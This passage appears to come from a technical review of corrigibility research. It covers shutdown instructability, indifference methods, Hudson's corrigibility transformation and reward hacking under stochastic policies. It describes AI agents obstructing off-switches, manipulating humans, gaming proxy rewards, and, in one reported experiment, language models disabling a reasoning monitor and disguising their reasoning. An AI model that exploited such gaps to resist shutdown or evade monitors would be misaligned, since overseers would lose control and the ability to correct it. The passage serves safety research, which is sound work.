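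Requiring deterministic policies doesn't prevent this, because the agent can still randomize by basing its choice on any irrelevant random fact it can observe, such as whether the last digit of a timestamp is odd. A better remedy is to apply caution to each policy in the support of the mixture. Only B then passes, and the designer gives up 4 units of average reward.

An optimizer has a reason to find such mixtures. Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm, their Algorithm 4, that maximizes a reward R over policies subject to the three conditions as constraints:

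maximize E[R] subject to obedience, vigilance and E[U₀] ≥ 0.

If some policy satisfies the constraints, the algorithm's output is shutdown instructable by definition. In the example, the algorithm returns B if it searches only deterministic policies. If it also searches policies that choose A with probability p and B otherwise, the average value of shutdown is 1 − 2p and the average reward is 2 + 8p. The constraint allows p up to one half, and reward rises with p, so the algorithm returns the policy that chooses A and B with equal probability.

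This is a small case of a constrained Markov decision process, in which an agent maximizes one expected total while keeping others within limits. Eitan Altman's textbook *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) is a standard treatment. Each expected total is linear in the mixture's weights, so finding the best mixture is a linear programme. With one limit, the best mixture may need two deterministic policies, and each further limit can add one more.

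The obedience constraint, as Carey and Everitt write it, requires obedience with probability 1. A mixture of policies meets it only if every policy in its support does, so mixing gives the optimizer no room to disobey. If the required probability is lowered to 0.999, the agent can disobey with probability 0.001 and choose the situations where disobeying earns the most reward. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations, the human asks for shutdown in all of them, and refusing earns 500 in one situation and 5 in each of the others. The agent then earns the most by refusing every request in the first situation and obeying all the rest. Limiting the probability of refusal to 0.001 in each situation prevents this, but it also removes most of the reward from refusing.

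Carey and Everitt are frank about a larger obstacle. Vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility function, and a designer who knew that function could simply build an agent to maximize it. In practice the designer will use estimates. If the estimated average value of shutdown is too high by d, the true value may be as low as −d, and the guarantee becomes

E[U] ≥ −d − (e + q)L.

### Bounds for agents that learn and plan imperfectly

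The calculations so far take the probability of disobedience as given. Nayebi derives one from the agent's objective and the quality of its planning. The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five scores:

α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅.

In order, the scores reward waiting for the human's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, having little impact on the world, and doing the task. The task score lies between −B and B. The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps wide enough that success at the task can't make up for acting without approval, lying or causing avoidable impact.

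The proof for the one-round game covers stochastic policies directly, since it lets the assistant draw its message and action from a distribution. Suppose the assistant sometimes acts without approval or switches itself off. Moving that probability onto waiting raises its expected score by at least Δ₁ per unit of probability, where

Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅.

An optimal assistant therefore never does either. The same exchange shows what an imperfect assistant might do: if its score is within ε of the best possible, the probability of these moves is at most ε/Δ₁. Similar exchanges cover lying, with Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅, and avoidable impact, with Δ₃ = |c|α₄ − 2Bα₅, where c is the smallest impact penalty other than zero. Adding the three gives the one-round theorem:

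P(failure) ≤ ε (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

For example, suppose the weights are 20, 10, 8, 4 and 1, with B = 1 and c = −1. The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ are then 18, 10 and 2, and the sum in brackets is about 0.66. If ε is 0.01, the assistant fails with probability at most 0.0066. If the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average, the human's expected utility is at least −B times the failure probability, a bound of the same form as −eL.

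In this game, the assistant only has to wait to obey, because under the rules it shuts off whenever the human refuses approval. Carey and Everitt's model separates the agent's decision to stop from the shutdown itself, so it can represent an agent that has already created subagents that keep running.

Several assumptions decide whether the bound is useful:

- The error in the learned objective must be small on every possible history. Nayebi's abstract speaks of mean-squared error, but the theorem uses the maximum. An error of 1 on one history in a million gives a mean-squared error of only 0.000001, and a capable planner may seek out that history.
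- Nayebi measures the planner's shortfall against the true objective, which a planner with only the learned one can't check. If the developer measures it against the learned objective, the same exchange argument works with ε equal to that shortfall plus twice the worst error.
- Multiplying all five weights by ten makes the margins ten times wider, but it also multiplies the effect of any error in the scores by ten. Only the relative sizes of the weights can improve the bound.
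- Small impact penalties weaken it. With c = −0.6 in the numerical example, Δ₃ falls from 2 to 0.4 and the bound becomes about four times larger. In a workshop version of the paper published in 2026, Nayebi suggests rounding the penalties or ignoring those below a threshold.

The multi-round theorem lets the assistant act T times and create subagents that inherit its objective. Nayebi discounts later rounds by a factor γ and bounds the probability of any failure by

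ε′ × C′ × (1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹).

Here ε′ is the planner's shortfall plus 4/(1 − γ) times the largest error in any round. C′ is the earlier sum of reciprocals, but with each margin first reduced by an allowance for the effect of one changed move on later rounds.

The last factor grows exponentially with the number of rounds. A failure in a late round costs the assistant little discounted score, so a small total shortfall is compatible with a high probability of failing late. With γ = 0.9, the factor grows as follows:

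| Rounds | Factor multiplying the bound |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 17 |
| 50 | about 1,700 |
| 100 | about 339,000 |

At 100 rounds, the bound is less than 1 only if ε′ × C′ is below about three in a million. A limit p on the probability of failure in each round would be much more useful, because the total probability of failure over T rounds would then be at most Tp.

The theorem also requires each margin to exceed the allowance for later rounds, which rules out most discount factors. The allowance is 2γ/(1 − γ) times the largest possible score in a round. That score is more than 4α₄, because the first four weights are all at least α₄, while Δ₃ is less than α₄. The condition can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, or γ < 1/9. Nayebi's limit of 1/3 for the most favourable case is too high because it doesn't account for the need to raise the three larger weights along with α₄. For larger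 discount factors, Nayebi proposes clipping the rewards to reduce the allowance.

Two further parts of the theorem give little protection. The first is a condition for net benefit to the human over many rounds. It requires g, the lowest expected task utility in any round without a failure, to be at least B, the highest possible task utility. So g must equal B, and the permitted error is then zero. The second concerns a meter of lost control that runs from 0 to 1. If no failure occurs in T rounds, the probability that the meter ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and ten rounds, this bound is 0.988, close to the trivial bound of 1.

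Nayebi's workshop version describes the results as independent of any model architecture and not a ready-made solution for current language models. It describes the natural next step as learning the five scores well.

Nayebi also considers how to check an agent that someone may have altered. No algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the probability of a violation is ever above zero. Nayebi therefore proposes to run the agent repeatedly for a limited number of steps and declare it safe if the estimated frequency of violations is below one quarter. This can work when the agent and its environment are both deterministic, because a violation then happens on every run or on none. The formal definition of safety requires a probability of exactly zero, but a stochastic agent that violates corrigibility in 1 per cent of runs would usually pass the test.

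## Handling ties between accepting and resisting correction

Nayebi's bound depends on a margin in value between waiting for approval and acting without it. Indifference methods deliberately set such a margin to zero by making correction and being left alone equally valuable to the agent, which creates a tie that the objective doesn't break.

### Utility indifference

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns on humanity. A capable AI would take control of the detonator first. Armstrong's proposal was to make it indifferent to the explosion. Let X be a random event, with X = 1 setting off the explosives, and group together all the possible worlds that have the same history up to X. In each group, a new utility function v corrects the worlds where X = 1:

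v(ω) = u(ω) − U(E₁) + U(E₀).

Here u is the original utility, and U(E₁) and U(E₀) are its averages over the group's worlds with X = 1 and X = 0. If the AI expects a utility of 80 if it survives and 0 if it is destroyed, the correction adds 80 to the worlds with an explosion. Both outcomes then average 80, so the AI has no reason to change the odds of an explosion.

Soares and colleagues applied the idea to a shutdown button. Their agent gets its ordinary utility U_N if nobody presses the button. If somebody does, it gets a shutdown utility U_S plus a correction that depends on its first action a:

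f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a].

Suppose, as an illustration, that the task is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and people press the button half the time unless the agent obstructs it:

| First action | Chance of a press | Value without f | Value with f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Obstruct it, at a cost of 1 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 9 |
| Obstruct it, at no cost | 0.1 | 9 | 10 |

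Without the correction, the agent obstructs the button even when doing so loses ordinary value. Soares and colleagues prove that, with the correction, the agent won't give up any ordinary value to change the chance of a press. But their theorem compares actions whose ordinary values differ, so it doesn't cover the last row, where obstruction loses no ordinary value and ties with leaving the button alone.

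How exact the correction must be depends on how much utility the agent loses by obstructing the button. Suppose the designer adds a fixed amount c to the agent's utility for shutdown instead of calculating f. With the numbers above, an agent that loses 1 unit of utility by obstructing the button leaves it alone as long as c is at least 7.75. If the loss falls to 0.01, c has to be at least 9.98. If c goes above 10, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed, provided it loses little enough utility by doing so. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the less utility an agent loses through manipulation, the closer the added amount has to be to the exact value.

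A small loss of task value can also break the tie in the wrong direction. In another example from Soares and colleagues, an agent writes control software for heavy machinery and can make the machinery stop when somebody presses the button. Suppose this feature reduces task value by 0.1 and prevents damage worth 1,000 during a shutdown. The correction compensates the agent for the damage, so the agent scores 10 without the feature and 9.9 with it, and leaves the feature out. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however small the loss and however large the damage.

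Armstrong (2017), in *Indifference and compensatory rewards*, observed that all these methods can be seen as paying the agent the difference between two expected values. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, use such a payment to switch an agent from one reward function, R, to another, R′. At the switch, the agent receives

C = V*(R) − V(R′),

where V*(R) is the most it could have expected under the old reward and V(R′) is what it now expects under the new one. They prove that the agent acts optimally for R before the switch and for R′ afterwards.

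In their example, a robot gives wristbands to adults at a concert and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. Half the attendees are adults, two thirds of attendees appear to be in their true age group, and a human checks 1 per cent of the robot's decisions and penalizes mistakes. Without correction, the robot expects a total reward of 0.99 per attendee from giving everyone a wristband and about 0.50 from giving them only to people who look adult. The correction cancels the income from drinks, which leaves −0.0050 for the first policy and −0.0033 for the second, so the robot now prefers the second policy by only 0.0017.

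Armstrong and O'Rourke also point out that the correction isn't stable. An agent that deleted it would neither gain nor lose expected reward, so keeping this safety mechanism and deleting it are also tied. They suggest breaking the tie by cancelling only a share 1 − ε of V(R′), with ε small. In the wristband example, ε would have to stay below about 0.0034. Above that, the robot's remaining stake in drink sales outweighs the penalties, and it goes back to giving everyone a wristband.

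### Causal indifference

Utility indifference compares cases by conditioning on whether somebody presses the button, which gives the agent a reason to arrange for presses to coincide with bad luck. Taylor (2016), in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, describes an alternative that simulates an intervention on the button with a hidden three-sided die:

- With a small probability ε, the die shows a, and a mechanism stops the button from going down.
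- With the same probability ε, it shows b, and a mechanism pushes the button down.
- Otherwise neither mechanism activates, and the button works normally.

The agent sees the button but not the die. Its utility is

U = q[X = a]U_a + (1 − q)[X = b]U_b,

where X is the result of the die, each square bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, U_a is the task utility, U_b is the shutdown utility and q sets the balance between them. The agent cares only about the rare cases in which a mechanism controls the button. Since physical force on the button makes no difference in those cases, the agent has no reason to press or block it.

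This fixes the machinery example. With q = ½ and the common factor ε left out, the software with the stop feature scores ½ × 9.9 + ½ × 0 = 4.95. Without the feature, it scores ½ × 10 − ½ × 1,000 = −495. The agent now prepares for shutdown because cases where shutdown happens have half the weight in its score. When obstructing the button has no penalty, it still ties with leaving the button alone, since both score 5.

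Taylor gives two reasons why the scheme fails. One is that the agent accepts bad bets. In the cases it optimizes for, the button's position is independent of whether a human wanted to press it. Suppose humans want to press it half the time, and someone offers the agent a bet that gains 10 if the button's position differs from what the humans wanted and loses 9 if it matches, in units that both utility functions count. The agent values the bet at +0.5 and accepts, but in practice it loses 9 almost every time.

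The other failure is that people may attack the AI by other means if they try to press the button and it doesn't go down. Such attacks reduce U_a in exactly the cases where the die shows a, so the agent has a reason to prevent them, perhaps by manipulating people. The agent then strictly prefers to resist correction, so no tie-breaking rule would fix the problem. Taylor attributed both failures to the agent ignoring the cases that almost always occur, and was unsure whether any form of indifference avoids them.

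A related formula in *Indifference utility functions* also relies on a rare failure. After a press, the agent's utility function fails to change with probability ε. The formula compensates the agent for the utility it would have expected if somebody had pressed the button and the change had failed. In the earlier coin example, an agent that builds the arm is compensated for tails, which is worth nothing, so building the arm ties with watching, as it does under causal indifference.

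### "Some" and "every" optimal policy

Any choice between tied actions is optimal, whether random or deterministic, so "some optimal policy is safe" and "every optimal policy is safe" are different claims. In the button example, when obstruction carries no penalty, the first claim is true and the second is false. An agent that always obstructs the button is optimal, and so is one that obstructs it only on certain days or in 3 per cent of runs. The agent's behaviour depends on details outside the objective, such as the order in which a program lists the actions or tendencies left by training.

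Carey and Everitt's results on indifference require an assumption about every optimal choice. They show that utility indifference gives weak shutdown instructability and causal indifference gives full shutdown instructability, but only under several assumptions. One assumption for utility indifference is that every optimal first decision leaves the human vigilant. The corresponding assumption for causal indifference is that optimal policies ensure vigilance and are cautious. For obedience, they need only assume that some policy is obedient, because a large penalty for ignoring a request makes disobedience strictly worse.

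Both schemes rely mainly on the assumption about vigilance, which can fail. In Carey and Everitt's counterexample, the agent under either scheme manipulates the human, because that earns more reward, and then obeys whatever the manipulated human asks. The human's expected utility is −¼, worse than shutdown. If manipulation earned the agent nothing extra, honesty would also be optimal, but the schemes would still permit manipulation.

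Some objectives leave the agent no choice but to randomize. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* formalizes an idea of Chris Olah's: score each action as if it couldn't affect the shutdown button, using the probability of a press that results from the agent's own policy. A policy is optimal if every action in its support has the highest score. The example has four actions:

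| Action | Is the button pressed? | Utility if unpressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | No | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | Yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | No | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the agent always shuts down at once, nobody presses the button, so it would score more by making 10 paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, somebody presses the button, so it would score more by shutting down. The only optimal policy is to choose each of these two actions with probability one half. The chance of a press is then also one half, and both actions score 5, while the other two score 2.5 and 4.5.

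The tie holds only at those exact odds, and the resulting behaviour is poor. When the agent shuts down, nobody has asked it to, and when it makes paperclips, somebody presses the button. Its actual utility is 0 in both cases, although each action scores 5.

In a ten-step version where the human presses the button once the agent has made eight paperclips, two optimal policies both score 5, but only one obeys the button. Under either policy, half the time the agent makes seven paperclips and shuts down. The rest of the time, an agent following the first policy makes eight, sees the press and shuts down, while one following the second ignores the button and makes all ten. A proof that some optimal policy stops when told to would be correct here, but it wouldn't guarantee that the agent stops, because the agent might follow the second policy.

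### A bonus for accepting correction

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, defines corrigibility in terms of every action an optimal agent might take. The description here follows the version of August 2026. A goal G consists of a reward function R and a discount factor, and the state of the world includes the agent's current goal. People can change the goal, or shut the agent down, by sending a signal through designated channels. Let P be the true transition probabilities. Let P_C be the same except that, in some chosen set of states, designated signals leave the goal unchanged. Hudson calls G corrigible if, in every state and for every choice of that set,

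{a : some optimal policy under P has π(a|s) > 0} = {a : some optimal policy under P_C has π(a|s) > 0}.

The possibility of being updated must not change the set of optimal actions. Suppose that blocking the update channel ties with leaving it alone when updates are possible, but is worse when they aren't. Blocking is then optimal only when updates are possible, so the goal isn't met, even though leaving the channel alone is optimal in both cases.

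The definition uses positive probability, so it applies unchanged to stochastic policies. But it compares only which actions are optimal, not how often the agent takes them. If two routes tie, the goal would still count as corrigible even if an optimal agent chose the route that avoids its supervisor with 90 per cent probability when updates are possible and 50 per cent when they aren't.

Hudson's transformation turns an ordinary goal into a corrigible one. It applies to goals that Hudson calls basic, meaning that the reward doesn't depend directly on what the agent's goal is. There are four steps:

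1. Make the agent myopic, with a discount factor of 0, and reward each action immediately with its predicted long-run value under the original goal. The agent no longer protects its goal for the sake of future reward, but the predictions still favour actions that prevent updates.
2. Add a free option to refuse updates. Every action a now has two versions, a₀, which refuses any update that arrives, and a₁, which accepts it. Paying to prevent updates is now a waste, since refusing them costs nothing.
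3. Reward both versions with the predicted value of refusing. The agent then picks the same base action as before, but is indifferent between refusing and accepting.
4. Break that tie with a constant bonus δ for accepting.

The resulting reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q(s, a₀) + δ · [i = 1],

where Q(s, a₀) is the expected discounted reward, under the original goal, of taking action a while refusing updates and then continuing to pursue that goal. Hudson illustrates the method with a variant of the off-switch game, in which an agent can pay to unplug its off-switch. Suppose the task is worth 10, unplugging costs 1, people ask the agent to stop half the time and δ is 2:

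| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task, refuse | 10 | 10 |
| Do the task, accept | 5 | 12 |
| Unplug and do the task, refuse | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug and do the task, accept | 9 | 11 |

The original goal favours refusing, and the transformed goal favours doing the task and accepting. The bonus rewards the decision to accept, whether or not an update arrives, so the agent gains nothing by provoking one. The accepting and refusing versions of an action use the same prediction, so any error in it cancels and the gap between them is always δ. With utility indifference, an error in either of the two expected values would break the tie.

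### What the theorem covers

Hudson's Theorem 3.1 has two parts, the first of which is that the transformed goal is corrigible. This is because a designated signal can't change the goal of an agent that refuses it, so Q(s, a₀) is the same whether or not updates are possible. Every action therefore has the same reward in both cases, and the set of best actions is the same too.

The second part is that the transformation costs nothing in performance until the first update signal, as long as the world responds to the agent's actions and not to which goal it has. This part concerns one particular optimal policy. The transformed agent must give each base action the same total probability as the original agent did, always in the version that accepts updates:

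π′(a₁|s) = π(a₀|s) + π(a₁|s).

This stipulation matters when base actions tie. Suppose one job pays 10 immediately and another pays an amount worth 10 today, but only after a supervisor's check that produces an update signal half the time. The original agent can refuse updates, so the jobs tie. If it picks the first and the transformed agent picks the second, they earn on average 10 and 5 respectively before any signal arrives. Both choices are optimal for the transformed goal, but the theorem guarantees equal performance only if the two agents break the tie in the same way.

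Ties also limit the first part. Hudson notes in a footnote that the transformation doesn't strictly discourage actions that prevent updates without leaving the agent worse off. If unplugging didn't lower the values in the table above, doing the task and accepting would be worth 12 with or without unplugging. The same actions would be optimal whether or not updates were possible, so the goal would still count as corrigible, yet an optimal agent could unplug its off-switch every time. Raising δ wouldn't help, because both actions get the bonus. Hudson advises building the update channels so that disrupting them leaves the agent worse off.

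Utility indifference doesn't work well when an agent can create other agents. An extension addresses this by subtracting a penalty from any action known to create an incorrigible agent. The penalty is larger than the greatest possible difference in value between two actions, so the penalized actions are strictly worse than the alternatives. The designer has to list these actions in advance, and Hudson suggests training a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a first approximation of the list.

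### How large the bonus must be for a noisy agent

For a perfect optimizer, any bonus above zero is enough. An agent that chooses by chance needs a larger one. A common model of noisy choice is the softmax rule, under which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(value/T), where T is the temperature. With two options that differ by δ, the agent refuses with probability

P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ/T)).

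The same formula holds for any number of base actions, because the bonus multiplies the weight of every accepting version by the same factor.

| δ/T | Chance of refusing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 2 | 12% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

The agent needs a bonus of about 4.6 times the temperature to accept 99 per cent of requests. Even with a bonus of ten times the temperature, an agent that samples its choice independently for each of 1,000 requests has a 4.4 per cent chance of refusing at least one.

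If there is one way to unplug, the softmax agent does it with probability 1/(1 + exp(c/T)), where c is the cost of unplugging and T is the temperature, regardless of the bonus. The total probability rises with the number of ways to disrupt the channel. With 100 ways, the agent picks one of them 40 per cent of the time if c = 5T for each, and 0.45 per cent of the time if c = 10T. So even if a designer has made refusals rare, the agent may still often disable its off-switch.

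Noise affects the indifference methods more, because an agent choosing between two exactly tied options picks each 50 per cent of the time at any temperature above zero. Taylor's die also multiplies every difference in value by its small probability ε. In the machinery example, if ε is 0.001 and T is 1, a gap of 500 becomes 0.5, and the agent leaves out the stop feature 38 per cent of the time. The designer can prevent this by dividing the whole utility function by ε.

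These figures apply to an agent whose choices follow a softmax over the values of its actions. A language model's temperature setting rescales its token scores, which need not match the values of actions under any objective. Developers therefore have to measure the refusal rate, because they can't calculate it from δ and the temperature setting.

### Experiments

Hudson tested the transformation in two small gridworlds, simulated worlds made of square tiles. In the first, an agent has to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile sends a shutdown signal with probability 0.9. Only one tile is a designated channel, but the agent can disable either by pressing a button. It should disable the undesignated tile, leave the designated one working and accept shutdown there. The reward for reaching the goal is 32, and δ is 8.

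Hudson trained 64 agents with each of five methods and evaluated them at temperature 0. When both tiles were active at the start, the results were:

| Method | Accepted shutdown | Refused shutdown | Disabled the designated tile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Reward of 2 for being shut down | 6% | 78% | 11% |
| Reward of 128 for being shut down | 9% | 75% | 11% |
| No option to refuse | 0% | 0% | 63% |
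| Corrigibility transformation | 89% | 0% | 3% |

The maximum was about 90 per cent because the tile sends no signal in a tenth of crossings, and the transformed agents came close to it. Most of the agents with no option to refuse disabled the tile, which was their only way to avoid shutdown there, so taking away refusal did not make them obey.

The zero in the refusal column was measured at temperature 0, where an agent always takes its most probable action. An agent that gives acceptance a probability of 51 per cent therefore gets the same score as one that gives it 99.99 per cent. The test shows that the agents learned which option is better, but not how often they would refuse if they sampled their actions.

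In the second gridworld, an agent collects ripe and unripe fruit. If it picks an unripe fruit that a supervisor is watching, it receives an update signal with probability 0.9, and an agent that accepts the update switches to a policy of picking only ripe fruit. Hudson trained agents with each method 32 times, with δ = 2, and tested each agent in 1,024 random layouts at each of three densities of fruit. As fruit became scarcer, the transformed agents had acceptance rates of 98, 98 and 95 per cent and refusal rates of 0, 0 and 0.19 per cent. Standard agents refused about 95 per cent of the time. Agents with no option to refuse mostly avoided the watched fruit, so they collected less ripe fruit.

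A large reward for being updated worked nearly as well when fruit was plentiful, with an acceptance rate of 96 per cent, but the rate fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce. Hudson thinks the agents received this reward too rarely to learn from it reliably. Rewarding correction also gives agents a reason to seek it. In the first gridworld, the best strategy for an agent with the large shutdown reward is to keep stepping back onto the designated tile until a signal comes, although the trained agents didn't learn to do this.

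The transformation's reward depends on a prediction of what happens when the agent refuses, which is hard to learn because a well-trained agent hardly ever refuses. Hudson offers two remedies. When no signal arrives, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcomes, so the agent can learn about one from the other. The developer can also override some of the agent's acceptances at random during training, and do so less often as training goes on.

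A third experiment used three language models on coding tasks that they could complete only by cheating, while another model monitored their reasoning. Hudson compared a prompt that gave the models the ordinary goal with one that described its transformed version. The models disabled the monitor in 73 per cent of cases under the first prompt and 1 per cent under the second. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent, while the rate of successful cheating stayed at around 90 per cent. But the second prompt told the models not to disable the monitor, so the result may reflect instruction-following. The experiment didn't test whether a bonus learned in training would have the same effect.

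In *Defining corrigible and useful goals*, a forum version of the paper, Hudson argues that the method doesn't depend on models being goal-directed, because the transformed rewards consistently reinforce corrigible behaviour. This holds for the choice between accepting and refusing correction, where accepting always earns δ more, but not for ways of disrupting the update channel that leave the reward unchanged. An agent that picks up such a habit by chance in training would have no incentive to lose it.

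## Checking which policies a theorem covers

An objective can be safe for deterministic agents simply because they have so few policies to choose from. A finite decision process has finitely many deterministic policies, which assign one action to each state, but infinitely many stochastic ones, which assign probabilities to actions. A guarantee about the best achievable value still holds when stochastic policies are allowed, since none of them can beat the best deterministic policy. But a pair that includes a stochastic policy may violate a guarantee about every pair of policies.

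### Unhackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, prove the clearest case. They consider a designer who can't write down the true reward and trains the agent on a proxy for it. A proxy is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, with

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π),

where J is the expected total reward. If there is no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and raising its expected value never lowers the true one. A proxy passes automatically if it is trivial (every policy gets the same value) or equivalent to the true reward (both rank all policies in the same order). The interesting question is whether any other proxy passes.

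In one example, a robot decides which rooms to clean among an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable for a deterministic robot. To increase the proxy, the robot must clean at least one more of the counted rooms, which adds at least 1 to the true reward. Skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true reward doesn't fall.

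A robot that randomizes can do worse. If it cleans the attic and the kitchen, the proxy is 1 and the true reward is 2. If it instead always cleans the attic and cleans the bedroom one time in ten, both average 1.1. This change raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers the true reward by 0.9.

The guarantee for deterministic policies depended on a tie under the proxy, which gives no reward for cleaning the kitchen. Cleaning the attic alone therefore scores the same as cleaning the attic and the kitchen. Adding any small chance of cleaning the bedroom to the attic-only policy breaks the tie in its favour, even though it is the worse policy. The kitchen could stand for anything a designer leaves out of the reward, such as keeping a shutdown button in working order.

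Many natural proxies are hackable even for deterministic robots. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though the true value of cleaning those two is twice as high. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is unhackable if the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but raising the last value to 3 makes it hackable, because that room is then worth more than the other two together.

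### Why mixing breaks the guarantee

The simplest proof by Skalse and colleagues uses a policy that makes a random draw at the start. In the example, the robot cleans every room with probability λ and otherwise cleans nothing, so its expected true reward is 3λ and its expected proxy reward is 2λ. Cleaning the attic and the kitchen has a true reward of 2, which the random policy matches at λ = 2/3, and a proxy reward of 1, which it matches at λ = 1/2. At a value in between, such as λ = 7/12, the random policy has an expected true reward of 1.75 and an expected proxy reward of about 1.17, so switching to it from cleaning the attic and the kitchen raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward.

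The same construction works whenever some policy falls at different points on the two rewards' scales from worst to best. If every policy falls at the same point on both scales, the rewards rank all policies identically, and the proxy is equivalent to the true reward.

A policy that looks only at the current state can't usually carry out such a draw, because it has no way to remember the result. For these policies the proof is geometric. Let F(s, a) be the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is linear in these visit frequencies:

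J = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a).

Each policy is a point in a space of visit frequencies, and policies with the same expected reward lie on a flat surface. The deterministic policies are finitely many separate points, and stochastic policies fill the gaps between them. Two such surfaces pass through any point inside the filled region, one for the proxy reward and one for the true reward. If they tilt differently, they cross, and between them is a wedge where the proxy reward is higher than at that point and the true reward is lower. However narrow the wedge is, it contains some stochastic policy, but it may contain no deterministic ones.

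Theorem 1 of the paper covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. Any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on such a set are equivalent on it. Corollary 1 applies this result to the set of all stochastic policies that depend only on the current state.

Theorem 2 gives the opposite result for finite sets of policies, such as the set of deterministic policies. If at least two policies in the set have different visit frequencies, every reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent. The proof constructs one by gradually changing the true reward into its negative and stopping at the first point where the ranking of policies changes. At that point, some pair of policies has become tied, but no pair has reversed order.

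The robot example shows how the first result turns into the second. Suppose the robot can set the probability of cleaning each room to any multiple of 1/N, and the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and w for the kitchen, with w at most 1. The hardest case is when the robot lowers the kitchen's probability from 1 to 0 and raises another room's by (N − 1)/N. The true reward falls by 1/N, so the proxy must not rise, which requires w to be at least 1 − 1/N.

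| Probabilities the robot can use | Smallest safe proxy reward for the kitchen |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 |
| Multiples of 1/2 | 0.5 |
| Multiples of 1/10 | 0.9 |
| Multiples of 1/100 | 0.99 |
| Any | 1 |

A computer stores probabilities with limited precision, so a software agent technically has finitely many policies. This doesn't help the designer much, because at such fine precision the proxy has to be almost exactly right.

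### Nearly deterministic agents

Corollary 2 shows that a designer cannot exclude the troublesome policies by requiring the agent to be almost deterministic or almost optimal for the proxy. It covers the set of policies that give some action a probability of at least δ in every state, for any δ below 1, and the set within ε of the best proxy value, for any ε above 0. Each set contains an open set, so Theorem 1 applies to both.

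A robot that always cleans the attic and the kitchen, and cleans the bedroom 99 times in 100, has a proxy reward of 1.99 and a true reward of 2.99. A robot that always cleans the attic and the bedroom but never the kitchen gets 2 for each reward. Both robots make every choice with at least 99 per cent probability and are within 0.01 of the best proxy value, but switching from the first to the second loses 0.99 of true reward. The loss comes from skipping the kitchen, so it doesn't shrink as the first robot becomes more nearly deterministic. The randomness only breaks what would otherwise be a tie in proxy reward.

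### What a designer can still guarantee

Skalse and colleagues call their definition of hackability arguably too strict and stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. The definition counts every pair of policies, including pairs that no training process would ever move between. They suggest relaxing it, for instance by ignoring pairs whose true values differ by no more than some tolerance.

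The robot's proxy passes that relaxed test with a tolerance of 1, for a reason that applies to other proxies too. The true reward is the proxy plus whatever the proxy leaves out, J_true = J_proxy + J_rest. If the proxy rises, the true reward can fall only by less than the difference between the largest and smallest values of J_rest. This holds for both deterministic and stochastic policies. The bound is useful when the omitted part is small, such as one room. If it is the damage from an agent that nobody can shut down, the bound may be too large to help.

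Restricting where the agent randomizes can also restore the exact guarantee. If the robot decides deterministically about the attic and the bedroom and randomizes only about the kitchen, the proxy that omits the kitchen is unhackable again. Skalse and colleagues give a similar example of an infinite set, in which the agent may mix freely between two policies with equal proxy value.

Another option is to prove the guarantee for a very small set of policies. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) start from a human-written proxy reward and learn a correction from people's preferences between pairs of runs. They prove that, once further corrections stop changing the agent's optimal policy, the repaired reward is unhackable relative to the set containing that policy and a reference policy supplied in advance.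 The proof assumes, among other things, that the preferences contain no errors.

Because expected reward is linear, the result also holds if the agent picks randomly between those two policies at the start, whatever the odds. It doesn't extend to other policies the agent might pass through in training. In the paper's experiments, training for longer on the repaired reward kept or improved performance in simulated traffic control and pandemic planning, but eventually worsened it in simulated insulin dosing.

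### Shutdown avoidance under random choice

Some theorems also hold for stochastic policies, including one that poses a problem for corrigibility. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) prove that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown. They model shutdown as a terminal state, which the agent can never leave, and consider agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future. They define "most" by counting the ways to rearrange a reward function's rewards among the states. If the agent could settle in at least two other states, then for every reward function, at least as many rearrangements favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown as favour shutdown, and for some reward functions those that favour avoiding shutdown are the majority.

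The theorem allows a random environment, but the paper defines policies as deterministic. This restriction matters little for an optimal agent, but it means the theorem doesn't cover a noisy agent that often chooses suboptimal actions.
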